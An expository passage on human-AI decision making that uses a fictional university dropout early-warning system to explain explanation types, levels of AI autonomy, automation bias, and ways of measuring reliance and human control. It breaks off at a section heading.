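# Choosing Explanations and the Degree of AI Autonomy in Human-AI Decisions

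## Background: AI advice, explanations and autonomy

Human-AI decision making is the use of an AI system to help a person settle a question for which the person stays responsible, such as whether to grant a loan, which disease a patient has, or whether a defendant will return to court. Usually the system supplies a prediction or recommendation, and the person follows or ignores it. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 80 papers that tested this on human subjects. According to the survey, the common reason for keeping a person involved is that full automation raises safety, ethical and legal concerns in high-stakes fields, while unaided human work is slow and can be inaccurate.

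Many newer systems do more than advise and can send messages or change records themselves, either after a person approves the step or while a person watches. Whoever builds or buys such a system must therefore choose what kind of reason it gives for its output and how much it decides or does without a person. Engineers faced both choices long before machine learning. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA report on airliner cockpits, asked whether an automatic system should change a setting by itself and inform the pilot, or wait for the pilot's acknowledgement. They also asked whether it should tell the pilot why.

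### The officer and her list

Suppose a university uses an early-warning system, software that estimates from student records who is likely to drop out. In the first weeks of the autumn term, it gives a student-support officer a list of forty students. She will spend the next month working through the list, and any time she spends meeting a student who is doing fine is time she can't spend with someone else.

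*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scene involving two students, composed from fieldwork at a public college in Ontario. One is a nineteen-year-old whom the model flagged largely because of her postal code, her funding source and her status as the first in her family to attend college. She is managing well. The other is an international student who is struggling with coursework in his third language. International students had completed their programmes at high rates in the historical data, so the model scores him as likely to succeed and does not flag him. The officer first hears of him when he fails to register for the winter term. The college bought the system from a vendor, and none of its staff can look up the reasons for either score.

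The definitions below need a third student: number 17 on the list, a first-year for whom the system estimates a 70% chance of dropping out. The system flags everyone above 50%, and for her it recommends a tutoring place. (She and her figures are fictional.)

### One output, six explanations

An explanation strategy is the kind of reason a system gives for its output. A global explanation describes how the system works in general, and a local explanation explains one particular output. In the table, every strategy below the top row is local.

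| Strategy | What it contains | What the officer reads about student 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Global | How the system works in general | Across all students, missed assignments count most, then log-ins to the course site, then unpaid fees. |
| Feature attribution | How much each input counted towards the output | The average risk is 30%. Two missed assignments added 25 points, a drop in log-ins added 20, and good school grades took off 5. |
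| Example-based | Similar past cases and their outcomes | Of the ten past students most like her, seven left within the year. |
| Counterfactual | A change in the input that would have changed the output | Had she handed in both assignments, her risk would have been below 50% and she would not be on the list. |
| Contrastive | Why this option rather than a named other | Tutoring rather than financial-aid counselling, because she has missed assignments but owes no fees. |
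| Deductive | A derivation from stated rules and the facts of the case | A first-year who misses two assignments and does not log in for 14 days gets a tutoring offer. She missed two and last logged in 16 days ago, so she gets the offer. |

Counterfactual and contrastive explanations are easy to confuse. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the student's record that would remove the flag, while a contrastive explanation compares two possible outputs for the same record.

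The counterfactual is also easy to overinterpret. Handing in both assignments would have lowered the student's score, but whether it would have kept her at the university is a causal question, which a model that predicts from past records does not answer. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026), following Dickerman and Hernán, notes that what-if estimates rest on the same unverifiable assumptions as causal inference. It adds that most early-warning systems show counsellors who is at risk but not when the risk peaks. None of the six sentences in the table shows this either. The causal caveat matters in practice because some developers want to turn counterfactuals into advice on what to change, known as recourse. *From Student Risk Prediction to SC2R* (2026) proposes this for education.

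A deductive explanation is accurate only if the system applies the rule. If a statistical model produced the 70% and the software attached a matching rule afterwards, the officer reads an argument that was not used to produce the output.

Local explanations of flags are also limited to the students who are flagged. A feature attribution would help the officer with the nineteen-year-old because it would show the weight on her postal code, which the officer could object to. The international student has no flag, so the officer has no explanation to read about him. A global explanation might help him more if it showed that the model treats international status as a sign of success.

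### Autonomy as a decision about the person's part

AI autonomy is how much a system decides or does without a person's involvement. The officer's university could run the same early-warning system in at least three ways:

- The system recommends. It shows student 17's name and the suggestion of a tutoring place, and nothing further happens until the officer writes to her.
- The system acts after approval. It reserves the place, drafts the e-mail and waits for the officer's click.
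- The system acts unless stopped. It will send the offer at five o'clock on Friday unless the officer cancels it.

The versions use the same model, data and 70% figure, but differ in what happens when the officer does nothing. If she is ill for a week, student 17 gets no help under the version that recommends or the one that needs her approval. Under the version that acts unless stopped, student 17 gets her offer of help, and so does the nineteen-year-old who doesn't need one.

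Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a deliberate design decision, separate from capability. An agent here is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, while a program that can only do arithmetic but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy. Feng and colleagues take one agent with a fixed model, tools and computer, give it one request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States), and sketch how it would behave at five levels of autonomy, from a user who operates it to a user who only observes. The sketches are thought experiments, not tests with users, and Feng and colleagues grant that capability can influence autonomy in practice. The distinction is still sound enough to be useful, because it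 means that a better model is not by itself a reason to remove the approval step.

Even the recommending version automates more than it seems to. The officer writes every e-mail herself, but the system determines whom she looks at. Wiener and Curry counted warning systems as automation because these systems take over monitoring, even when a person still takes every action.

### Trust and reliance

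Trust is a person's attitude towards the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice or leaving its action in place. Either can occur without the other. Wiener and Curry describe a Texas International DC-9 that was taking off from Denver when its control column began to shake, which signals an imminent stall. The airspeed and pitch readings were normal, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on take-off before. They aborted anyway, and the aircraft overran the runway, with severe damage and some injuries. According to the report, the crew probably had little choice but to treat the warning as real. They relied on the warning, though a questionnaire might well have shown that they had little trust in it.

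Overreliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, as the officer does if she gives a tutoring place to the nineteen-year-old who is managing well. Underreliance means rejecting the output when it is right. For example, student 17 is about to leave, but the officer strikes her off the list because she seemed cheerful at the welcome day. Appropriate reliance means both following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong, as the officer does if she keeps student 17 and removes the nineteen-year-old. Accepting all forty names would also give student 17 a place, but the officer would be using no judgement.

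These definitions assume that somebody can establish the right output, which is difficult with students. McConvey and colleagues cite the criticism that the likelihood of dropping out is not a reliable proxy for needing help, so a system can predict a student's risk correctly and still be wrong about whether that student should get the tutoring place.

### Control and the feeling of control

Human control is a person's actual ability to change or stop the outcome. An interface can make people feel in control without giving them that ability. Suppose the officer has to approve forty offers late on a Friday, with no time to open a single record. She clicks forty times, and the university's log shows forty human decisions. Feng and colleagues list this kind of meaningless rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of agents that ask only for approval. At the highest level of autonomy they describe,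 the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch. These would give the officer real but limited control, since she could halt all the offers but not correct an individual one.

Institutions can also mistake one for the other. McConvey and colleagues used 168,550 student records to test six ways of making a model's outputs fairer when a college cannot see inside or change its vendor's model. The adjustments moved errors between groups of students without consistently reducing the disparities, and two of the six favoured groups that were already better off. A college that watched only its fairness metrics could see them converge and feel in charge while the errors affecting its students stayed the same or grew. The study covers one institution and simulates the vendor's restrictions, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

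### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over information that contradicts it, or to stop looking for such information. Research on it developed around aviation. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into omission errors and commission errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, as when the officer overlooks the international student. In a commission error, a person follows an automated directive without checking it against other information, or even though other information contradicts it. The officer makes one if she gives the nineteen-year-old the tutoring place because of the flag when the student's good marks are on the same screen.

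In one of the studies, 80 undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could err but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on another six.

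Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (commission errors), although their instruments showed that the directives were wrong. Only one participant made no commission errors, and 23.1% made all six. Participants made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, on average judging its directives to be correct about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

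Despite automation bias, the aid helped overall. Participants who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those who worked alone. Removing the aid would have eliminated the bias but led to more mistakes in total. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how much worse the missed events are than the routine ones, which can't be determined from a laboratory game with students.

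Skitka also gives two accounts of why people make commission errors. They may never look at the other information, or they may look at it and discount it. The difference matters a great deal for the design of explanations, because an officer who never opens the student's record needs something that makes her open it, while one who reads the good marks and dismisses them needs a reason to weigh them differently.

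### The out-of-the-loop problem

A person who only monitors a system gradually loses awareness of what it is doing and the skill to take over from it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and some early cases come from aviation. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light while the autopilot held their altitude. The autopilot disengaged, nobody noticed the slow descent, and the aircraft flew into the ground with its instruments working. Wiener and Curry, who recount the accident, also heard from a flight training manager that good first officers became inactive or complacent after only eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011, and that his airline had doubled part of their training for command of an older aircraft. This evidence of declining skill came from trainers, and as of 1980 no accident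 report had named lost flying skill as a cause.

The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process control, the running of industrial plants. It describes a designer who regards human operators as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Manual skills decay without use, but the operator needs more skill than usual during a takeover because something is wrong with the plant. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas someone who must suddenly take over has no such preparation. Monitoring is also difficult, since vigilance studies had shown that even a highly motivated person can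 keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where little happens.

Bainbridge's deepest objection is that operators cannot properly check a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than they do, faster and using more variables. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and the company has already found their judgment inadequate. She calls this an "impossible task", and adds that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

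The officer's position resembles the plant operator's in some respects. After two years of approving offers, she will have read few student records from start to finish, and a successor who never drew up the list by hand will have no list of her own to compare it with. Bainbridge worried about the same succession in plants, where former manual operators bring skills to the monitoring job that later ones cannot have. But the officer has days to think, while the operator of a failing plant may have seconds, and Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed. A National Academies chapter on air traffic control is similarly cautious about applying findings from other fields to its own, since most knowledge of how people deal with automation comes from cockpits and, to a lesser extent, from manufacturing and process control. The findings on skill loss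 probably apply to office decisions better than those on split-second takeover do. However, office users face time pressure too when an AI agent completes dozens of steps while they are still reading the first.

### Two opposed expectations

Explanations seem the natural remedy, and both of the early works on automation recommend something similar. Wiener and Curry's guidelines include making the system easy to interpret, so that the operator can detect improper operation and diagnose faults. Bainbridge argued that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria that the person can follow, and work at a pace they can keep up with, even where this is technically less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace back through it to find where the disagreement begins. One might therefore expect explanations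 to make more autonomy safe. The university could let its system act unless stopped, because the officer would see from the reasons which offers to stop.

The opposite expectation, which has roots in the same two works, is that explanations mainly make people more willing to accept what the system does. Wiener and Curry feared that the logic of cleverer warning systems might become too complex for operators to check, and that operators would then rely on them too much. Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn from a display so well made that they could take it in without thinking, and she observed that people who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An officer can likewise see that an explanation is there and sounds sensible, and move on to the next name without thinking it through.

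The officer's decisions about the nineteen-year-old and student 17 can help distinguish between the two expectations. If explanations make autonomy safe, adding them should lead her to cancel more of the mistaken offers while still letting the good ones go out. If explanations mainly make her more likely to accept the system's decisions, she will cancel fewer offers of either kind, and may well report more trust in the system as her overreliance grows.

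## Measuring decision quality, trust and control

Explanations might make the officer better at stopping mistakes, or they might only make her more likely to accept the AI's recommendations. To tell which, an evaluator must count her decisions in several ways, because how often people follow an AI system and how good their decisions are can change independently. Researchers often conflate the two, according to *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*.

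### One hundred cases

Suppose the university tries out its early-warning system on the records of 100 past students, so that it already knows who left. An officer reads each record and answers "leave" or "stay". She then sees the system's answer and gives a final one. Before she sees any advice, she and the system are both right about 58 students. Only the system is right about 22, only the officer is right about 12, and both are wrong about the other 8. (These figures are fictional too.)

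Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of cases. The officer alone scores 70% (58 + 12) and the system alone scores 80% (58 + 22). Their accuracy together is the share of her final answers that are right. Human-AI synergy means that they score higher together than either does alone, which here means above 80%. If she reached 75%, the advice would have helped her, but the university would have got more right answers from the system alone. The highest possible score is 92%, because she and the system are both wrong in eight cases. She would reach it by choosing the right answer in each of the 34 disagreements.

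The university now compares two ways of presenting the advice. With Design A, officers adopt the system's answer in 18 of the 22 cases where only the system is right, and keep their own in 5 of the 12 cases where only they are right. With Design B, the figures are 21 and 2. If nobody changes an answer that the system confirms, both designs score 81%, which is synergy because officers get one more case right than the system would alone. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would miss that officers using Design B adopt more of the system's correct answers but keep fewer of their own.

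| Measure | Formula | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy together | Right final answers ÷ all cases | 81/100 = 0.81 | 81/100 = 0.81 |
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 91/100 = 0.91 | 97/100 = 0.97 |
| Switch rate | Changes to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 25/34 = 0.74 | 31/34 = 0.91 |
| Overreliance | Wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs | 15/20 = 0.75 | 18/20 = 0.90 |
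| Underreliance | Right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs | 4/80 = 0.05 | 1/80 = 0.01 |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to a right AI answer ÷ cases where only the AI was right | 18/22 = 0.82 | 21/22 = 0.95 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Own right answers kept ÷ cases where only the person was right | 5/12 = 0.42 | 2/12 = 0.17 |

The agreement rate is easy to collect but can mislead. The officer and the system agreed on 66 students before she saw any advice, so she would agree with it 66% of the time even if she ignored it. The switch rate leaves those cases out, but it still doesn't measure whether the advice was right. A vendor could present Design B's 97% as a success, although three of the six extra agreements are mistakes. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found each of these two rates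 in eight of them.

Overreliance needs more care because researchers use different denominators, which anyone comparing studies should check first. In Design A, officers accept 15 of the system's 20 wrong outputs, or 75%. In eight of those 15 cases, they had already made the same mistake themselves. If the evaluator counts only the wrong outputs for which the officers started out right, they accept 7 of 12, or 58%. One formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides those 7 by all 34 disagreements, which gives 21%.

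Researchers also disagree about how to count the eight shared mistakes. Ten of Raees and Papangelis's 22 studies count them as overreliance, which the two call the traditional view. Another ten follow Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), who leave these cases out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* because the advice only confirmed what the person already believed. Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical difference between a system that persuades a person to make an error and one that fails to correct an error she has already made. The remaining two studies assess whether the technology's influence on the final decision was beneficial or detrimental. Leaving the shared mistakes out makes sense when judging how the advice affects people, but they have to be included when judging how many errors reach students.

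The last two measures in the table, introduced by Schemmer and colleagues, show the difference between the designs most clearly. Compared with Design A, Design B gains three cases in which officers rightly change their minds and loses three in which they rightly keep their initial decision. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found the same trade-off in a real experiment. When explanations included examples, RAIR was 0.3 to 32.9% higher than when they showed only features, and RSR was 1.0 to 24.6% lower than with no explanation. Both intervals are wide, so the size of the trade-off is less certain than its direction.

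The two measures also give a condition for synergy. Call the number of cases where only the AI is right CA, and the number where only the person is right IA. Schemmer and colleagues show that the pair beats the AI if

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA,

that is, if the person rescues more cases than she spoils. In Design A she rescues five and spoils four, and in Design B she rescues two and spoils one.

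This inequality compares the pair only with the AI. Suppose a software update makes the system worse, so that only the system is right in 12 cases and only the officer is right in 22. She would now score 80% by herself and the system 70%. If RAIR and RSR stayed the same, Design A would score about 77% and Design B about 73%. Both designs would satisfy the inequality but do worse than the officer without advice. When the person is more accurate than the AI, the pair must also satisfy RAIR × CA > (1 − RSR) × IA to outperform the person. A tie between the designs at 81% should not reassure the university, because Design B loses more accuracy when the system deteriorates.

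All of this assumes yes-or-no answers. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance the person moved towards the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. An officer who first puts a student's risk at 40%, sees the system's estimate of 70% and settles on 60% has a weight of advice of 20/30, or 0.67.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

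An officer can lose points by following the system too often or too rarely, or by following it at a sensible rate but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two losses by comparing people with an imaginary decision-maker who uses all the available information perfectly.

The calculation starts from two scores. The baseline is this ideal decision-maker's score if she must always follow the same party. She would follow the system and score 80. The benchmark is her score if she can choose which party to follow in each case, which is 92 if she can tell all the cases apart. The gap of 12 is the most that combining the officer and the system can add.

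The next score limits the ideal decision-maker to following the system exactly as often as real people did. Officers using Design A followed it in 25 of the 34 disagreements. The ideal decision-maker would spend 22 of those on the cases where the system is right, but would have to waste three on cases where it is wrong, and would score 89. The losses are therefore:

- **Reliance loss**, from following at the wrong rate: (92 − 89) ÷ 12 = 0.25.
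- **Discrimination loss**, from following in the wrong cases: (89 − 81) ÷ 12 = 0.67.

Officers using Design B followed the system in 31 disagreements. The best possible score at that rate is 83, so the reliance loss is 0.75 and the discrimination loss is 0.17. The total loss is the same for both designs, but Design A's officers need help recognising which outputs are wrong, whereas Design B's officers would first have to accept fewer outputs.

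With Design B, people accept advice more readily than with Design A, but they are practically no better at spotting bad advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory to measure these two tendencies separately. The hit rate (HR) is the share of right advice that a person accepts, and the false alarm rate (FAR) is the share of wrong advice that they accept. The ability to discriminate is d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR), where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In the 34 disagreements, d′ is 0.70 for Design A and 0.72 for Design B. The bias measure, c = −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)], is −0.56 for Design A and −1.33 for Design B, and a lower value means a greater readiness to accept. Design B's discrimination loss is small because someone who accepts nearly all advice has few choices left to get wrong.

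The verdict that Design B's officers follow the system too often holds only if officers can recognise some of its mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which they can't. If the system's mistakes were random, the officers' best policy would be to follow it in all 34 disagreements, since it is right in 22 of them, and Design B would be closer to the ideal than Design A. Design A's officers do seem to recognise some mistakes, because they score 81, whereas officers who followed the system in 25 disagreements picked at random would score about 77. Nobody knows how much better they could do, so 92 is an upper limit. Guo and colleagues also calculate a lower limit, by grouping similar cases and letting the ideal decision-maker respond only to the group.

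The method helped Guo and colleagues explain the results of older experiments. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice, and explanations did not significantly improve their performance. Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but find that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so general reminders that it is fallible would not have helped much. In another experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to detect fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even choosing perfectly, case by case, whether to follow it would barely have improved on always following it, so no explanation could have produced much synergy.

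Guo and colleagues' method needs a record of what the person would have answered alone. It allows only two choices, the person's answer or the AI's, so it does not yet cover estimates that fall between them.

### What people report about themselves

In trust questionnaires, people rate how far they agree with statements about the system. Schemmer and colleagues used four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI", each rated on a seven-point scale. The answers were strongly correlated (Cronbach's alpha, the usual index of this, was 0.89 out of 1), which suggests that they measure one attitude but does not show that the attitude predicts behaviour.

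In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people recruited online judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's answer, and half also saw the words that had counted most towards it. Average trust was 4.45 without the highlighted words and 4.40 with them, so from the questionnaire alone, the explanations would have seemed to have no effect. But RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, which could easily be chance. Schemmer and colleagues infer that people did not simply accept more advice whether or not it was correct. They may be right, but the data are also compatible with a fall in RSR of about ten points.

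Trust did matter when they compared individuals. More trusting participants adopted more of the right advice but kept fewer of their own right answers. Elsewhere the link between attitude and behaviour is moderate at best. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's self-rated reliance and how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so the ratings account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Spillner and colleagues found only a weak correlation between trust and reliance. In the 2026 study, people who used the underlying evidence more rated their reliance lower, so a low rating may come from a careful user. A trust score taken at the end of a session averages over good and bad outputs, so it cannot show whether the person trusted the right ones.

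Workload scales have a similar weakness. The best known, the NASA Task Load Index, asks people to rate a task's mental, physical and time demands and their own performance, effort and frustration. If the officer reports little mental effort, the explanations may have made the records easier to judge, or she may have stopped reading the records. The evaluator can tell these apart by logging how long the officer spends on each student and whether she opens the file.

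Evaluators often measure control with a single question, such as "How much control did you have over the decision?" With only one item, they can't check whether people understood it consistently. The officer might take it to mean control over her own click, the system or what happens to the student. After her forty Friday clicks, she could honestly answer six out of seven. The question measures how much control she feels she has, so evaluators need a separate test of how much she actually has. The feeling is still worth measuring, because an officer who wrongly believes that she can't stop an offer won't try.

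### Testing control with planted errors

The direct way to test whether a person can stop a system's mistakes is to plant some and record whether the person stops them. Skitka's flight simulation used this method. The version proposed below extends it to a system that acts unless stopped, and has not been validated.

Over several weeks, the early-warning system prepares 200 tutoring offers, each of which goes out on Friday at five unless the officer cancels it. The evaluator replaces 20 of them with errors of kinds that the system is known to make. Some go to students who are managing well, like the nineteen-year-old, and others offer tutoring to a student who needs financial advice. The officer knows that the system can be wrong, but not how often or where. The offers end up in a test mailbox, so no student receives a planted one. The evaluator then counts:

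- errors that she **notices**, which means that she flags or cancels the offer without a prompt;
- errors that she **stops** before five o'clock on Friday;
- errors that she **corrects**, so that the right offer is ready while it can still help;
- sound offers that she cancels by mistake.

Without the last count, an officer who cancelled everything would get a perfect score for stopping errors.

Suppose she notices 11 of the 20 errors, stops 7 and corrects 5, and cancels 9 of the 180 sound offers. Her rate of timely correction is 25%, and her rate of false stops is 5%. The intermediate counts show where control breaks down. She misses nine errors, a problem that better explanations might solve. She notices four others but does not stop them, and no explanation will help if the cancel button is three menus away or if she only reaches the file on Monday. She stops two more without correcting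 them, perhaps because the software lets her cancel an offer but not edit it.

Errors of omission need a separate test because a cancel button only works on offers that have been made. The evaluator can leave some students who clearly need help off the list, as the model did with the international student, and record whether the officer finds them.

The error rate in a test also matters, because Bainbridge's point about vigilance suggests that people catch fewer errors when errors are rare. A test with one mistake in every ten offers therefore probably overstates how well people would catch the errors of a system that goes wrong once in a thousand. Testing at several error rates would show how quickly performance falls as errors become rarer. If a single officer makes five corrections out of 20, the true rate could be from about 9% to 49%, so evaluators have reason to test many officers before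 drawing conclusions about the design.

This test carries over to the language-model agents of 2026 better than the reliance measures do. RAIR and RSR require a right answer for every case and a first answer from the person. Nobody gives a first answer for each step when an agent searches files, writes messages and changes records in forty steps, and Raees and Papangelis point out that generative AI output often has no fixed right answer. With planted errors, the evaluator only has to know what she changed. For these agents, "in time" means before the first irreversible step, which may come long after the error.

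### Building a fair comparison

Measuring what an explanation contributes requires four scores on the same cases: the person alone, the AI alone, the person with the AI's bare answer, and the person with the answer and its explanation. An evaluator who compares the person's score with the explanation only to the person's score alone credits the explanation with everything the bare answer achieved. The AI's own score takes no extra work to obtain and is needed to determine whether there is any synergy. The evaluator should also calculate these scores separately for each condition. When Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting re-arrest, participants performed about equally well whether or not they had answered before seeing the AI's advice. But the baselines and benchmarks differed between the two conditions, and participants who had answered first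 did better relative to theirs.

The evaluator must also know which cases the AI gets wrong and decide how many of them to include. Schemmer and colleagues' AI classified 86% of reviews correctly, so a random set of 16 would have contained about two errors, too few to measure anyone's RSR. They therefore gave each person eight correct and eight incorrect outputs, which made the AI's accuracy 50%. This is a sensible way to measure reliance, but the final accuracies of 54% without explanations and 56% with them describe people working with an AI that performed at chance. To estimate results in ordinary use, a reader can apply the measured RAIR and RSR to the ordinary mix of cases, as with the software update above, though this assumes that people behave the same way when errors are rare. The balance of the categories may also matter. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), lay participants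 chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue, with advice from either a balanced or an unbalanced model.

The usual way of measuring RAIR and RSR changes the task, because people must answer before they see the AI's advice. They may then hold on to their first answer, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this kept RAIR low in their experiment. If the real system will show its answer at once, the evaluator can estimate first answers from a separate group that works without the AI, as *Beyond AI advice* does for part of its data. However, the evaluator then doesn't know what any particular person would have answered.

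Stakes are usually low in these experiments. Schemmer and colleagues paid €5.83 plus 12 cents for each right answer, so a perfect score on all 16 reviews earned €1.92 more than a score of zero. People weigh the effort of checking against the gain, and a participant with little to gain may check less than an officer who will meet the student next week. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants or crowd workers, and nearly half gave them tasks unrelated to their expertise. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) adopts Doshi-Velez and Kim's distinction between application-grounded evaluations, which test real users on the real task, human-grounded evaluations, which test people on a simplified task, and functionally grounded evaluations, which use no people. Most of the evidence on explanations comes from human-grounded evaluations.

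Fifteen of the 22 studies used a real AI model, and seven used a simulated one, with outputs written in advance by the experimenter. Simulation lets experimenters control exactly when the AI is wrong, which the test with planted errors requires. But invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Copying errors the system has made in the past reduces this problem.

Each factor can vary between people, so that each participant sees one version, as in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, or within people, so that everyone sees all versions. The within-person comparison is more precise because each person is compared with herself. But an officer who has learned from explanations which records mislead the system will still know this when the explanations are removed. Varying the order helps only if the carry-over is similar in both directions. The between-person design is therefore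 safer for explanations that teach people something, although it needs more participants.

Finally, the evaluator should name her main measure before she collects data. The table above lists seven measures. If they were independent and the explanation had no effect, there would still be a 30% chance that at least one was significant at the usual 5% level. Choosing the main measure after seeing the results therefore adds to the risk of bias.

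### Reading effect sizes and interactions

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert results into a standardized mean difference. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individuals within the groups:

d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) ÷ pooled standard deviation.

For trust in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, this gives (4.40 − 4.45) ÷ 1.18, or −0.04, which is practically zero. For RAIR, their test statistic implies a d of about 0.28. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores are normally distributed, a d of 0.28 means that a random person from the group with explanations would have a higher RAIR than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time, against 50% if explanations made no difference. Because d depends on the spread as well as the effect, the same nine-point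 gain would give a larger d if people's scores varied less. It also doesn't measure how much harm an error does. Reports should always give the raw percentages alongside it.

The required sample size depends on the expected effect size, d. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual significance threshold, a study needs roughly 16 ÷ d² people in each group, which is 64 for a medium effect and 400 for a small one. The studies in Raees and Papangelis's review had 309 participants on average, enough to detect a d of about 0.32 when split into two groups. With 100 people per group, as Schemmer and colleagues had, the smallest d detectable with the same 80% chance is 0.4. If the true effect on RAIR is the 0.28 they observed, an exact repetition would miss it about half the time. Adding more cases per person helps less than it seems to, because sixteen answers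 from one participant are not independent.

Many of the most important claims about explanations concern an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, the claim that explanations help people catch errors requires explanations to change people's acceptance of right advice differently from their acceptance of wrong advice. If acceptance of both rises equally, accuracy will still improve whenever the AI is right in most disagreements, even though people haven't become better at catching errors.

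An interaction can change sign depending on the scale used to measure it. Acceptance of right advice is 14 percentage points higher with Design B than with Design A, and acceptance of wrong advice is 25 points higher, so Design B appears to make people less discerning. On the scale of the logarithm of the odds, which statistical models of yes-or-no choices usually use, the increases are 1.54 and 1.27, so Design B appears to make people slightly more discerning. Reporting all four acceptance rates lets readers see the basis for either conclusion. In a between-person experiment with two factors, detecting an interaction also takes about four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size.

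*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is a good example of careful reporting. Adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke its advice down by type of input. The paper explicitly rejects the conclusion that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the effect of explanations on following the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice (p = .387). Nor does the experiment establish that explanations have no effect on discernment. The estimated interaction corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.15, where 1 means no interaction, and its 95% interval of about 0.83 to 1.59 is compatible with both a useful improvement in discernment and a slight deterioration.

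## Choosing how much the AI decides

The early-warning system could recommend, act after approval, or act unless stopped. These are three points on a longer range that engineers have been dividing up since the 1970s. Their scales help a designer list the options, but each scale leaves out something the university needs to know.

### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how people control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms, and distinguished ten levels of computer control over a decision. The table paraphrases the wording that later became standard.

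| Level | What the computer does | What happens with student 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The officer reads the record and decides. |
| 2 | Lists all the options | She sees every kind of support the university offers. |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | She sees tutoring and financial-aid counselling. |
| 4 | Recommends one | She sees tutoring. |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The e-mail waits for her click. |
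| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes in time | The e-mail goes out on Friday at five. |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The e-mail goes out and she gets a notice. |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | She can look the offer up. |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if the computer judges it necessary | She hears only about offers that the software classes as unusual. |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | She has no part in it. |

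The university's three versions are levels 4, 5 and 6. The largest step for the officer is from 5 to 6, because from level 6 on her silence counts as consent. At levels 7, 8 and 9 she has no power over the e-mail, and the levels differ only in what she finds out afterwards.

A single number can't describe the whole system, however. The version at level 4 for tutoring is much higher on the scale for selecting the forty students, because nobody approves that selection. The scale also leaves out the length of the veto period. Veto periods of five minutes and five days are both level 6, although the officer has time to read forty records only if given five days.

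### Four stages

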